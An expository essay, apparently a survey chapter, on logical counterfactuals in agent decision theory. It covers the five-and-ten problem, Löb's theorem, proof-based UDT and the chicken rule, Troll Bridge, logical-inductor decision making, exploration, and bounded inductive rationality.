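The second line of the argument moves from "P is provable" to "the agent finds a proof". *Question/Issue with the 5/10 Problem*, a forum post, objects that these are different claims. If the agent acts on the first relevant proof it finds, a proof in favour of the $10 might come earlier and end the search. The agent would have to prove in advance that this won't happen, and the post argues that the agent can't. An agent that looks only for a proof of P avoids this problem, but the post calls it a strange agent whose designer has doomed it to take at most $5.

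The objection about order does not apply to the program above. The program keeps searching even if it finds a proof in favour of the $10, and it returns 10 only after checking every candidate proof up to the limit. If a proof of P lies within the limit, the agent returns 5, whatever order it searches in. The design is not obviously absurd, because the same program would correctly take the $5 if the universe really paid nothing for taking the $10.

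Proof length is a more serious difficulty. The code guarantees only that the agent finds proofs of at most k characters, while the ordinary form of Löb's theorem concerns proofs of any length. That form applies only if PA can prove that the agent finds a proof of P within its limit whenever P has a proof of any length, and the code does not establish this.

Critch's version of the theorem fills the gap. Let □ₖP mean "P has a proof of at most k characters", and let P(k) be the statement P about an agent with search limit k. PA can prove, for all k at once, that □ₖP(k) implies P(k). By Critch's theorem, PA therefore proves P(k) for every k above some threshold. An agent whose search limit is above that threshold must take the $5, because taking the $10 would earn it 10 and make P(k) false.

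The theorem requires the search limit, k, to grow fast enough compared with the length of the proofs involved. Critch's proof follows the same steps as the ordinary proof but also counts characters. As k grows, the proofs get longer mainly because they must write down k, and doubling k adds only one binary digit. A limit of 10¹⁰⁰ characters takes 333 binary digits to write. Proofs about other proofs add some length, but Critch expects this overhead to be modest in practical theorem provers.

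Intuition is unreliable here. Critch describes a program called FairBot, which plays the prisoner's dilemma and cooperates if it finds a proof of at most k characters that its opponent will cooperate. When two FairBots meet, both find such a proof and cooperate if k is large, though one might expect both searches to fail because each program seems to be waiting for the other. Critch asked dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists what the two programs would do, and none at first gave a correct answer with a valid argument.

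However, Critch proves that a threshold exists without calculating it. Even with an alphabet of two symbols, there are more than 10³⁰⁰ strings of 1,000 characters, so no physical computer could check them all. A real machine would need a more selective search, and PA would then have to prove that this search finds P if P has a short enough proof. The five-and-ten argument shows that the decision rule is flawed, but not that every practical theorem prover with this rule would take the $5.

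The objection about order is correct for agents that can act on a proof in favour of either bill. Benson-Tilsen (2014) points out in *UDT with Known Search Order* that the steps from "a proof exists" to "the agent finds it" cannot always be carried out. If they could, the same argument would prove that the agent takes the $10, and PA would be inconsistent. So the agent needs to know something about the order in which it searches for proofs.

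Benson-Tilsen gives the agent a halting oracle, an imaginary device that correctly answers whether any given statement is provable. This removes the limit on proof length, so the only remaining question is the order of the search. For each bill, the agent goes through a list of possible payoffs, asks whether PA proves that taking the bill leads to that payoff, and keeps the first one for which the answer is yes. It then takes the bill whose kept payoff is higher.

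Suppose the list for the $5 bill starts with 5 and the list for the $10 bill starts with 0. If PA proves that the agent does not take the $10, it also proves "if the agent takes the $10, it gets 0". The agent then keeps payoffs of 5 and 0 and takes the $5. So "the agent does not take the $10" is true if it is provable, and by Löb's theorem this means it is provable. If the list for the $10 bill starts with 10 instead, the agent keeps a payoff of 10 for that bill and takes it, even though the two programs' payoffs are otherwise the same.

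## Can an agent that decides by searching for proofs be made reliable?

Benson-Tilsen's agent can end up taking the worse bill because of the order in which it tries payoffs. An obvious repair is to have the agent try the best payoffs first for every action. Soares and Fallenstein describe an algorithm that does this and call it proof-based UDT. UDT stands for updateless decision theory, which developed from Dai's 2009 proposal. Under UDT, an agent chooses the policy that looked best before it made its present observations. In the two-bill problem and the twin dilemma the agent observes nothing before it acts, so a policy is just an action.

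```
UDT(E, A):
    for each outcome o, from best to worst:
        for each action a, in a fixed order:
            if PA proves "A = a → E = o":
                return a
    return the first action
```

Here A is the output of the agent's code and E is the outcome that the environment's code computes. The environment contains the agent, so E can depend on A. In the twin prisoner's dilemma the possible outcomes for the first program are 3, 2, 1 and 0, and the search runs like this:

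1. Outcome 3, cooperate. If the program cooperates, so does its twin, and the payoff is 2. PA has no proof that cooperating brings 3.
2. Outcome 3, defect. The twin defects too, and the payoff is 1, so again there is no proof.
3. Outcome 2, cooperate. PA proves that cooperating brings 2, because both machines run the same code. The algorithm returns "cooperate".

CDT needed a graph with a single node for the agent's action. With proof search, nobody has to mark where the agent is in the environment, because a proof about the payoff has to cover every place where the agent's output matters. The search would still work if the twin's code were in another programming language, provided PA could prove that the two programs give the same output.

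The first two steps need some care, though. If PA could prove that the program defects, it could also prove "if the program cooperates, it gets 3", because it could prove the if-clause false. The algorithm would then cooperate for a bad reason.

### Advice for someone else's program

This does go wrong when the algorithm evaluates a program other than itself. Soares and Fallenstein consider a program that always returns Low, in an environment that gives 3 for High, 2 for Med and 1 for Low. The algorithm has to work out which action would be best for this program.

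1. PA proves that the program does not return Med. This follows at once from its code.
2. PA therefore proves "if the program returns Med, the outcome is 3".
3. If the algorithm considers Med before High, it finds this proof and recommends Med.

The principle of explosion is enough to cause this without Löb's theorem, and the same thing can happen whenever PA can prove that a program avoids some action. Considering High first would give the right answer, but only by luck.

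An agent that runs the algorithm on its own code is safer. Suppose PA proves that this agent does not take some action a. Then PA also proves "if the agent takes a, the best outcome follows". The agent looks for proofs about the best outcome first, so it finds this one and takes a, unless it has already found a proof that another action brings the best outcome. Taking a would make PA's original proof wrong, so if PA proves only true statements, the agent must take the other action and get the best outcome. Under that assumption, either the agent does as well as possible or PA never proves that it avoids an action, in which case all the implications it finds are genuine.

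Soares and Fallenstein rest this argument on the consistency of PA, which is enough for the first action the agent considers. For later actions, the argument needs the slightly stronger assumption that PA never proves that a proof exists when there is none. Few people who use PA doubt either assumption.

The guarantee covers only outcomes that PA can prove will follow from some action. Suppose a lottery ticket has a 99% chance of winning $100 and the alternative is a certain $1. PA cannot prove that the ticket will win or that it will lose, so the agent takes the $1. When outcomes are random, an agent has to weigh them by their probabilities, and Soares and Fallenstein point out that this brings back the problem of conditioning on an action with probability zero.

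PA can also be too weak in a world without randomness. The environment may contain another agent that searches for proofs about this one, and the outcome may depend on that search finding nothing. But if PA is consistent, it cannot prove any statement to be unprovable in PA. An inconsistent theory proves everything, so such a proof would also establish that PA is consistent, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out. Adding the consistency of PA as an axiom settles some of these cases, but the stronger theory can't prove its own consistency either.

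Finally, the algorithm has to detect when no proof exists, which requires a halting oracle. Soares and Fallenstein accept this limitation because they offer the algorithm as a definition of the best choice, not as something to run.

### Playing chicken with the universe

An older repair, which Benson-Tilsen credits to Vladimir Nesov, adds a step before the agent considers any payoffs. For each action, the agent checks whether PA proves that it will not take that action. If it finds such a proof, it takes the action immediately. This is called the chicken rule, after the game in which two drivers head straight at each other and the first to swerve loses.

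The chicken rule removes a premise from the argument that led the five-and-ten agent to take the $5. That argument needed PA to show that if the agent provably doesn't take the $10, then it doesn't take the $10. With the rule in the code, a proof that the agent doesn't take the $10 would make it take the $10, so Löb's theorem can't be applied. If PA proves nothing false, no such proof exists, and the rule is never triggered. The agent then looks for payoffs, and no implication it finds can rest on a proof that it avoids the action.

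Trying the best outcome first has much the same effect, since the agent can prove that any action it provably avoids would lead to the best outcome. In a result MIRI released in October 2014, Benson-Tilsen shows that no other method makes a simple class of agents reliable. These agents are like the one with a list of payoffs for each bill, in universes where the payoff depends only on the action.

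If the first payoff an agent tries for some action is below the maximum, someone who knows its search order can build a universe where it passes over the best action, in the same way as the agent that tried 0 first for the $10 bill.

Benson-Tilsen still finds the chicken rule unsatisfying. The agent seems to sabotage its self-knowledge, since its code guarantees that PA can never prove that it won't take a given action. An agent able to rewrite its own code might not keep the rule. The rule also doesn't carry over neatly to agents that use probabilities. The natural version is to take any action that has probability zero, but in one framework for assigning probabilities to logical statements, this may only raise the probability to an infinitesimal, which is greater than zero but smaller than every positive fraction. The agent can then condition on the action, but it may judge the action badly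 if it would take it only in freakish circumstances, as in the case of the cosmic-ray machine.

### Agents made of provability statements

Researchers have also studied proof-based agents in provability logic, a simpler system than PA. It has the usual "and", "not" and "if", the symbol □ for "PA proves", and Löb's theorem as an axiom. A modal agent is one whose choice depends only on which statements of this kind are provable. Because the logic leaves out the details of programs and proofs, we can work out mechanically what such an agent does, without searching through actual proofs.

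The method assigns truth values in stages. At each stage, □X counts as true if X was true at every earlier stage. Stage 0 has no earlier stages, so every □ statement is true there. The values eventually stop changing, and the settled values are correct if PA proves nothing false.

Suppose proof-based UDT faces the five-and-ten problem and considers the $5 before the $10. Let F be "the agent takes the $5". The agent first checks whether PA proves "if F, the payoff is 10". Since taking the $5 pays 5, PA proves this exactly when it proves "not F". If there is a proof, the agent takes the $5. Otherwise, it moves on to the $10, for which the proof is easy. So F is equivalent to □(not F).

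| Stage | □(not F) | F |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | true | true |
| 1 | false | false |
| 2 and later | false | false |

F settles at false, and the agent takes the $10. If the agent considers the $10 first, it takes the $10 straight away. PA can then prove that the agent doesn't take the $5, and therefore that taking the $5 would yield 10. This implication is spurious but harmless, because the agent already has the best outcome.

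One hope was to define precisely what it means for one logical fact to cause another. The agent's output and the universe's payoff are both facts of arithmetic, and neither comes before the other in time. One could say that an action causes a payoff if PA proves that the action implies the payoff, as long as the agent's design keeps PA from proving the misleading implications. If the agent considers the $5 first, this definition correctly gives a payoff of 5 for taking the $5 and 10 for taking the $10.

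But the proposed definition also implies that picking up a $5 bill would make arithmetic inconsistent. F is true only at stage 0, where everything is provable, including contradictions. This corresponds to a theorem of PA, "if the agent takes the $5, PA is inconsistent". This result is harmless here because the payoffs don't depend on whether PA is consistent.

### Giving up a premise of Löb's theorem

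One could instead change the logic so that Löb's theorem no longer holds. Ahrenbach (2024), in *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents*, lists what its proof requires of an agent's beliefs:

- The agent can consider sentences that refer to its own beliefs.
- If it believes "if X then Y" and believes X, it believes Y.
- It believes every theorem of its logic.
- If it believes something, it believes that it believes it.

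The last of these is called positive introspection. Standard logics of knowledge include it, along with the principle that whatever an agent knows is true. Ahrenbach points out that if an agent in such a logic can reason about self-referential sentences, it knows "if I know X, then X" for every X. By Löb's theorem, it then knows every X, true or false.

Ahrenbach drops positive introspection and keeps the other three assumptions. One of the new logics replaces it with a weaker condition: an agent believes something only if, as far as it can tell, it might know it. Löb's theorem then fails, but the agent can believe something without believing that it believes it. The logic also has to give up the principle that an agent always notices when it lacks a belief, because that principle would bring positive introspection back.

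This may suit a model of a person, or of a machine with patchy access to its own state. It is less help to an agent that searches for proofs in PA, because proofs in PA can be checked within PA, so PA satisfies positive introspection whatever the designer wants. Losing Löb's theorem would also be a drawback, because programs that cooperate by finding proofs about each other depend on it, and Ahrenbach leaves open whether agents with the new logics would cooperate. Losing the theorem also would not help the algorithm give good advice to the program that always returns Low, because that failure does not depend on Löb's theorem.

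### A troll under the bridge

In *Troll Bridge*, Abram Demski describes a problem in which the payoff does depend on whether PA is consistent. An agent wants to cross a river. It can wade, which is unpleasant, or use a bridge with a troll underneath. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses it for a dumb reason, such as unsound logic.

| | PA is consistent | PA is inconsistent |
|---|---|---|
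| Agent crosses | +10 | −10 |
| Agent does not cross | 0 | 0 |

Demski credits the results to Sam Eisenstat. An earlier post, *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*, describes a similar problem without the troll, with payoffs of 10, 0 and 5. It argues against the idea that an agent can safely reason from a false supposition if its proofs are short compared with the shortest refutation of that supposition.

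The agent at the bridge looks for proofs of the form "this action implies this payoff" and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. If it finds nothing useful, it stays off the bridge. This design resists the spurious proofs of the five-and-ten problem. PA can nevertheless reason about it as follows:

1. Suppose PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".
2. Suppose also that the agent crosses.
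3. The agent's code lets it cross only if it has found a proof that crossing brings at least as much as staying off, so PA also proves "if the agent crosses, it gets +10", or the same with 0.
4. The two implications contradict each other unless the agent stays off the bridge, so PA proves that the agent doesn't cross.
5. From this PA can prove any payoff for crossing, including +10. It can also prove that it has such a proof, and that the agent crosses when it finds one. So PA proves that the agent crosses.
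6. PA has now proved both that the agent crosses and that it doesn't. PA is inconsistent, the troll blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
7. So if PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", then it is true that if the agent crosses, it gets −10.
8. By Löb's theorem, PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10".

The agent finds this proof, and also an easy one that staying off the bridge yields 0, so it wades through the stream. If PA is consistent, as nearly everyone believes, the agent has concluded that a safe bridge would blow up if the agent crossed it.

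### Was the agent right to stay off?

Several people who commented on the post thought so. An agent that acts only on proof cannot prove that PA is consistent, so it can't prove that the bridge is safe. One commenter explained that if the agent crosses, it must have proved that crossing is a good idea, and so proved its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Another pointed out that the conclusion is correct from the outside, since someone who knows the code and sees this agent step onto the bridge should infer that PA is inconsistent and expect an explosion.

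Demski agrees that a proof-based agent has to stay off the bridge, but he objects to its reasoning. He thinks the agent should be unsure what would happen if it crossed. Instead, it is certain of disaster, and it reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. He compares it to a chess player who sees a queen sacrifice that forces checkmate in four moves. The player thinks that only poor players put their queens in danger and that a poor player would bungle the checkmate, so the sacrifice would fail. The player has judged the move by what it would imply about their own skill, without first working out what the move does.

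When questioned, Demski conceded that a chess player whose skill varies from day to day may reasonably take a foolish-looking move as a sign that more mistakes are coming. He maintained that this inference is wrong only when the expected later mistakes are the sole reason for thinking the move foolish. He also conceded that the proof-based agent might be closer to the sensible player than to the crazy one, and he put more weight on a probabilistic version of the problem.

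In that version, the agent assigns probability 1 to whatever it can prove. Under its chicken rule, it crosses if it assigns probability zero to crossing. Otherwise it picks the action with the higher expected payoff, and stays off if the payoffs are equal. The troll blows up the bridge only if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose the agent can prove that crossing brings −10, but it crosses anyway. Its expected payoff from crossing was worse than from staying off, so it must have crossed because of the chicken rule. The troll therefore blows up the bridge. Löb's theorem applies as before, and the agent becomes certain that crossing brings −10.

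An ordinary gambler who saw a 1% risk of an explosion would value crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10, or 9.8, and would cross. Demski's agent doesn't cross even if the explosion would reduce its payoff by only 0.000001, because it doesn't weigh the risk. It can assign a low probability to its own inconsistency, but that probability doesn't affect its decision. This is much harder to defend than the caution of an agent that acts only on proof.

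One reply is that a real agent would not know all the consequences of its beliefs, so it might cross before it found the argument. But the argument is short, and once the agent finds it, it is no longer uncertain. Demski says that even an agent that uses logical induction might cross safely many times, collecting +10 each time, and then find the proof and stop crossing. Logical induction is a method by which a bounded reasoner assigns probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved, and improves them over time. Demski does not give the derivation for this case.

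Another commenter suggested that the agent could stop thinking before it reached the proof, or discard it afterwards. Demski answered that the agent would need a reliable way to tell which thoughts to avoid. If it stops early enough to miss a short proof, it will often stop before its other beliefs are any good.

An agent needs the chicken rule, or something like it, to block spurious proofs, which Demski regards as far more common than trolls. But the rule also gives the agent a way of crossing that counts as dumb, and the troll can punish that. Demski does not expect anyone to meet this troll, and he allows that the problem may just be too hard. It is useful as a test of what a theory of counterfactuals implies.

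### Counterfactuals as subjective beliefs

Demski argues in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (2021) that people have looked too hard for the one correct way to evaluate a logical counterfactual. He compares the problem to probability, whose axioms require only that a person's probabilities fit together. For example, the chances of rain and of no rain tomorrow must add up to 1, but the axioms do not determine how likely rain is. Similarly, an agent could hold almost any beliefs about what would happen if it acted differently, as long as they meet a few coherence conditions.

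The basic condition is that if B is true, and the agent believes X would hold if B did, then X must be true. A counterfactual about the action the agent takes must therefore match what happens, and the agent can test a counterfactual about an action by taking that action.

This blocks the Troll Bridge argument at the step from "the agent has proved that crossing is bad" to "it wouldn't cross for an ordinary reason". Suppose again that PA proves "if the agent crosses, it gets −10", and that the agent crosses. Demski's agent may still expect +10 from crossing, because its counterfactual beliefs don't have to follow from what it has proved. So it may have crossed because crossing looked good. That is not a dumb reason, so the troll leaves the bridge alone. The explosion no longer follows from the two suppositions, so the argument lacks the premise it needs to apply Löb's theorem, and the proof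 never appears.

A troll could instead punish any agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones. Demski replies that such a troll would punish every agent that doesn't reason like an EDT agent, and EDT agents don't cross. No agent could then cross safely, so staying off the bridge would not be a mistake.

One commenter objected that this agent would cross even if it had a proof that crossing brings −10, and asked why anyone should trust it in other situations. Demski accepts this consequence and argues that every solution must share it in some form, because an agent whose expectations follow every proven implication ends up refusing to cross. He adds that his agent will never actually see such a proof and only has to be disposed to cross if it did. On this view, an agent that has crossed many similar bridges safely would trust that record over a deduction. Whether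 that is reasonable seems to depend on whether one thinks "crossing implies −10" is any guide to what would happen if the agent crossed. The five-and-ten problem is a good reason to doubt that implications of this kind are.

Demski argues that if an agent's counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional expectations, someone can offer it a set of bets on which it is sure to lose. He therefore wants the two to agree in real situations but leaves them free to differ inside a hypothetical, such as the one in the Troll Bridge proof. In the real situation, both expectations for crossing can be +10.

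He had not worked out which conditions would produce this agreement, and a small Newcomb's problem shows why the basic condition is too weak. The transparent box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and the predictor is perfect. An agent starts with CDT's view that the contents don't depend on its choice. As an experiment, it takes only the opaque box and gets $10. It must accept that taking one box brought $10, but it can still believe that taking both would have brought $11. It never observes the result of a choice it didn't make, so no observation corrects this belief. A causal theorist would say the belief is correct. Demski counts it as a failure to learn, since the agent gets $1 every time it takes both boxes.

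Demski thought the most promising remedy was to use bets on an action's outcome that are refunded if the agent does something else. An agent that took one box could then neither win nor lose money on a claim about taking both, and beliefs that predict the payoffs of actual choices would gain influence. In the bridge problem, the price of such a bet would also have to stay the same when the agent merely proves that crossing implies disaster, which means giving up the usual formula for conditional probability. Demski had not constructed such bets, and he expected that an agent using them would probably still need the chicken rule.

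## Can an agent learn from experience what its other actions would bring?

People mostly judge their options from experience rather than proof. A program that faces a long series of similar choices could do the same. It would need a method, such as logical induction, for turning past results into probabilities for claims it can't yet prove, including claims about its own output.

### Prices on unproved statements

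Ordinary probability theory does not allow uncertainty about mathematics. If A implies B, then B must be at least as probable as A. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because every mathematical truth implies every other. A reasoner who obeys the rule must therefore be as sure of the digit as of the sum, even without having calculated it. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that can be unsure of the digit and improve its estimate over time.

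The reasoner expresses its probabilities as prices. A share in a statement is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of 50 cents stands for a probability of 50%. Each day the reasoner sets a price for every statement and has to buy or sell at that price. The traders are programs that read the prices and place orders. A slow theorem prover releases more proved statements each day.

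A trader exploits the market if its possible losses stay within a fixed limit while its possible gains grow without limit. Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever and a trader buys one share a day. If the theorem prover proves the statement on day 100, the trader has risked at most $50, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A trader can also profit without knowing which statements are true. Suppose it spends a total of $5 on ten shares in one statement at 20 cents each and ten in another at 30 cents each. If the theorem prover then shows that at least one of the two statements is true, the shares are worth at least $10.

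A logical inductor is a market that no efficiently computable trader can exploit. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of days. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that an algorithm can set the prices in such a market. Each day, the algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one and looks for prices at which the combined trader can gain almost nothing.

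Such prices exist because the traders' orders must change continuously as prices change. For example, a statement might be true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought below 50 cents and sold at 50 cents or above would leave no stable price. If its orders must change gradually from buying to selling as the price rises, it neither buys nor sells at some price in between.

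Any pattern that a fast program can find is a source of profit until prices reflect it. If no fast program can predict distant digits of π, for example, the price of "the nth digit is a 7" settles near 10 cents. But the guarantees only apply in the long run. The algorithm is far too slow to use, and no computable formula gives the time the price of a theorem will take to approach $1.

Garrabrant and colleagues also leave open how a reasoner should answer questions about impossible suppositions.

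### Choosing by price

An agent can use these prices to make decisions. Let A be its output and U its payoff. For each action a and each possible payoff x, the agent divides the price of "A = a and U = x" by the price of "A = a" to get the conditional probability of that payoff. It uses these probabilities to calculate each action's expected payoff, then takes the action with the highest. This is EDT with prices as probabilities. The hope is that the prices leave the agent's output uncertain until it acts, so that the price of "A = a" is not zero. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, suggests using logical induction in a similar way to judge whether an unfamiliar program will cooperate before any proof is available.

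Scott Garrabrant found in *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (2017) that the method can fail even on the two bills. The argument uses conditional contracts, which are bets that count only if the agent takes a certain action. Traders can build them from ordinary shares. To bet that taking the $10 pays $10, when the conditional price of that payoff is c, a trader buys one share in "A = 10 and U = 10" and sells c shares in "A = 10". The purchase costs as much as the sale brings in. If the agent takes the $5, both statements are false and the trader breaks even.

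The failure then goes as follows:

1. One trader starts with most of the money in the market.
2. It uses conditional contracts to hold the expected payoff at $5 for taking the $5 and at, say, $0 for taking the $10. No other trader has enough money to move these figures much.
3. The agent compares $5 with $0 and takes the $5.
4. The trader's contracts on the $5 were accurate, so it loses nothing on them. Its contracts on the $10 don't count.
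5. The trader has as much money as before, and does the same thing the next day.

The agent can keep taking the $5 forever. A rival trader that bets on the true payoff of the $10 makes no money, because its contracts are void too, so the market still meets the definition of a logical inductor. The five-and-ten problem can therefore arise without Löb's theorem.

The rich trader is a worst case, and the argument shows only that some logical inductors behave this way. One commenter on Garrabrant's post pointed out that this example can be fixed by giving everything already proved a probability of 1 and keeping the prices consistent with simple logic, since the payoffs of the two bills are easy to prove. The fix doesn't help when the agent can't prove the payoffs and has to generalize from experience, which is the case logical induction is meant for. Another commenter proposed giving money to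 traders that bet on every action, so that each action always has some minimum probability. But the rich trader loses money only if the agent sometimes takes the $10, so it isn't enough for the market to assign that action some probability.

### Taking the other bill now and then

Exploration makes the agent sometimes take the $10. Suppose it takes each bill on a random 1% of days and follows the prices on the rest. Whenever it takes the $10, the contracts count and the rich trader loses money. The trader can't afford this indefinitely, so the expected payoff for the $10 rises to its true value, and the agent then takes the $10 on all but about 1% of days. Exploration also gives the agent ordinary evidence about its unusual actions, which the machine that took the $10 only after a cosmic-ray strike lacked.

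This works only if the agent can't predict when it will explore. If the market could tell exploration days from the others, the rich trader could price the $10 correctly on exploration days and at $0 on the rest. The agent would never take the $10 on an ordinary day, so the trader would never lose money on the error. To keep exploration unpredictable, Demski and Garrabrant suggest a version of the chicken rule adapted to probabilities, in which the agent takes a different action if it becomes too sure of the one it will take.

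Exploration is risky because even one disastrous action may be unacceptable. In a repeated gamble the risk can be worthwhile, because what the agent learns improves its later choices. In a choice that comes only once, the agent would risk the worse action just to keep the denominator of a conditional probability above zero. People rarely need to explore this way. They can predict what would happen if they drove off a cliff without trying it, because the world seems to follow simple rules that carry over from other cases. A logical inductor may generalize in this way too, but its definition doesn't guarantee that it will do so for actions the agent never takes. In *Training Garrabrant inductors to predict counterfactuals*, Benson-Tilsen tried another source of evidence by having each agent compute what other agents in the same scheme did.

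### When exploration misleads

Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that applies for a job as a security guard, in a world where every agent explores. The interviewer can read the agent's program and wants a guard who wouldn't steal even if it could get away with it. The interviewer may be unable to foresee an exploratory theft and may see no point in punishing a one-off, so the agent finds that stealing is profitable. But if it starts to steal whenever stealing looks profitable, the interviewer can see this in its program and won't hire it. The agent's experience of unpredictable thefts is therefore a poor guide to what would happen if it stole habitually.

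In Garrabrant's version with the two bills, the agent keeps the bill it takes and also receives a reward that increases with p, the market's probability that the agent takes the $5. Suppose this reward is $100 × p. Because the market can't predict when the agent will explore, p is the same on days when the agent explores as on other days.

| Usual behaviour | Payoff for taking the $5 | Payoff for taking the $10 |
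|---|---|---|
| Takes the $5 (p = 0.99) | $104 | $109 |
| Takes the $10 (p = 0.01) | $6 | $11 |

When the agent explores, it finds that taking the $10 pays $5 more, whatever it usually does. It therefore settles on the $10 and gets about $11 a day, when it could get about $104. This agent uses conditional probabilities, as EDT requires, but it ends up reasoning like a CDT agent. Random exploration separates the action from whatever normally produces it, much as a causal intervention does. The same thing happens in a prisoner's dilemma against an opponent of similar power that tries to imitate the agent. While both cooperate, a random defection earns 3 instead of 2, so the agent learns to defect. The opponent learns to expect this and defects too.

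A predictor with less computing power than the agent causes the same trouble. In Agent Simulates Predictor, the agent faces Newcomb's problem and can run the predictor's whole program before choosing. Once it has calculated the prediction, it knows what is in the opaque box, and taking both boxes looks $1,000 better. The predictor can't simulate the agent, but it may be able to work out that this kind of agent takes both boxes. If so, it leaves the opaque box empty, and the agent loses the million because of its extra computing power. The LessWrong index page *Agent Simulates Predictor* lists posts on the case going back to one by cousin_it from about sixteen years ago. Exploration doesn't help, because the weaker predictor can't tell when the agent will explore.

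This difficulty disappears if the predictor can foresee exploration. When the agent explores by taking the $5, it gets the large reward because the predictor foresaw that choice, so the agent's experience supports taking the $5.

Garrabrant's second obstacle remains even then. Suppose the agent learns a random bit b that the powerful predictor doesn't know. If b is 1, the agent gets a large reward, say $100, provided the predictor expects that it would have taken the $5 had b been 0. The best plan is to take the $5 when b is 0 and the $10 when b is 1, which brings an average of (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50. But when the agent sees b = 0, the prediction no longer affects its reward, and when it sees b = 1, it can no longer affect what it would have done had b been 0. It therefore takes the $10 in both cases and averages $10.

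Before learning b, the agent would want to commit to the better plan. An agent using UDT would follow such a plan, but this requires earlier beliefs that cover every possible observation, and a logical inductor has no such beliefs to go back to. Garrabrant thinks the problem is common despite its odd set-up. For example, a poker player who bets the same way with good and bad cards gives up some money on particular hands to hide how good their cards are.

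### Deciding before the predictor looks

An agent could let weaker predictors anticipate its exploration by deciding early. *Predictable Exploration*, a post from October 2017, has the agent use a market that has run for less time to choose and explore, so that other agents that run their own markets for longer can predict the exploration. An earlier market has worked out less, so the post suggests two stages, in which the early market chooses a policy and the policy later determines the action. Against a weak predictor, the agent could settle on taking one box while its reasoning is still simple enough for the predictor to follow.

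If the agent consults the later market about its options, though, the old problem returns. That market may already reflect that the early stage did not choose to explore, so it again assigns a probability close to zero to some action the agent won't take.

A small formal model isolates this difficulty. The agent reports a probability distribution over payoffs for each available action, and the environment picks the action. It usually picks the one with the highest expected payoff according to these reports, but occasionally picks one at random. The agent starts with accurate probabilities for how it behaves in this environment, and it receives an observation that may reveal whether the next action will be random.

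Suppose the $5 and $10 bills are in two envelopes, and the agent observes both which envelope holds the $10 and whether its next action will be random. An agent that ignores the observation can safely condition on either action, because random actions keep both probabilities above zero, but it values each envelope at $7.50. An agent that uses the whole observation knows on most days that its action won't be random, so taking the other envelope has probability zero. The agent should use the information about where the $10 is and ignore the information about whether its action will be random. This is easy here because the two are separate parts of the observation. In general, evidence about the world and evidence about the agent's own choice are mixed together, and the model gives no rule for separating them.

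### Is success a fair test?

In this model, an agent does well if the distribution it reports for the action it actually takes matches the payoffs, and if its average payoff is high. On this view, good counterfactuals are the ones that successful agents have.

The second requirement is needed because the first does not detect the error in the five-and-ten problem. An agent that takes the $5 every day and expects $5 correctly predicts the result of the action it takes. Only its low income shows that its belief about the $10 is wrong.

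But an agent's success shows little about whether its beliefs about the actions it didn't take are accurate. An agent that takes the $10 does equally well whether it thinks taking the $5 would bring $5, nothing, or a fine of a million dollars, because choosing well requires only that it rank the best action first. Success also can't settle the dispute over Newcomb's problem, since a causal theorist will say that the predictor rewards people for being irrational.

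Demski and Garrabrant also argue that comparing how well different agents do in a problem requires someone to describe the problem as a world with a gap where the agent goes. A designer can do this from outside, but the agent can't observe the gap, and finding it is most of the problem. So a designer can reasonably use success to reject bad methods, but success doesn't tell the agent what to believe about an action it has never taken.

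### Testing whatever promises more

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) avoids assigning any payoff to actions the agent doesn't take. It illustrates why with a choice between two options. The first pays 1/2. The second pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the first, and 0 otherwise. An agent that knows all of mathematics can't choose the option it knows to be better, because if it takes the first, the second was worth 1, and if it takes the second, it gets 0 instead of 1/2.

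Their agent faces a sequence of choices with rewards between 0 and 1. In each round it chooses an option and estimates its reward. It also considers a list of hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent has to meet two conditions:

- In the long run, its estimates must not exceed its actual rewards on average.
- If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's own estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have tested it by following its advice, and the hypothesis must have failed. Failure means that the total of rewards minus promises, over the tests, falls without limit.

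With the $10 counting as 1 and the $5 as 0.5, this deals with the two bills:

1. An agent that always takes the $5 can't keep its estimates above 0.5 on average.
2. The hypothesis "take the $10 and get 1" promises more, so the agent has to test it.
3. Every test brings exactly 1, so rewards minus promises stay at 0 and the hypothesis never fails.
4. The agent may therefore reject it only finitely many times, after which its estimate must be 1.
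5. To earn what it estimates, the agent has to take the $10 in nearly every round.

A rich trader could keep the $10 undervalued without losing money. But under this approach, a low estimate of the $10 doesn't keep the agent from trying it, because the agent must test any claim that it pays well. In the offer with two options, the agent learns to take the certain 1/2, since the other option pays 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

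Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent from auctions. Each hypothesis recommends an action and bids the reward it promises, up to the money it has. The agent follows the highest bidder, which pays its bid and receives the reward. Each hypothesis also gets an allowance. The total handed out per round shrinks towards zero, but each hypothesis's allowance adds up without limit, so even one with a bad record can eventually pay for another test. The agent needs slightly more computing time than its hypotheses. Otherwise a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different action and promise the maximum reward, and the agent would never test it.

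They prove that if some option always gives at least a certain reward when the agent takes it, and a fast program can identify the option and the amount, then the agent receives at least that amount on average in the long run. A similar result covers rewards that are random, or that look random to any program with the agent's computing power. An agent choosing between a reward equal to a distant binary digit of π and a fixed reward of 0.6 therefore learns to take the 0.6, if such digits are as unpredictable as they appear.

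In Newcomb's problem with a reliable predictor, the first result leads the agent to take one box. The hypothesis that taking both boxes would bring the million and the extra $1,000 predicts a higher reward, but the opaque box is empty each time the agent tests it. Demski's learner with the $1 and $10 boxes could go on believing that taking both would have brought $11, whereas this agent has to test such a belief. A causal theorist can reply that a test on one day doesn't show what the second box would have added on another day. The theory leaves that quantity undefined, so it gives no answer.

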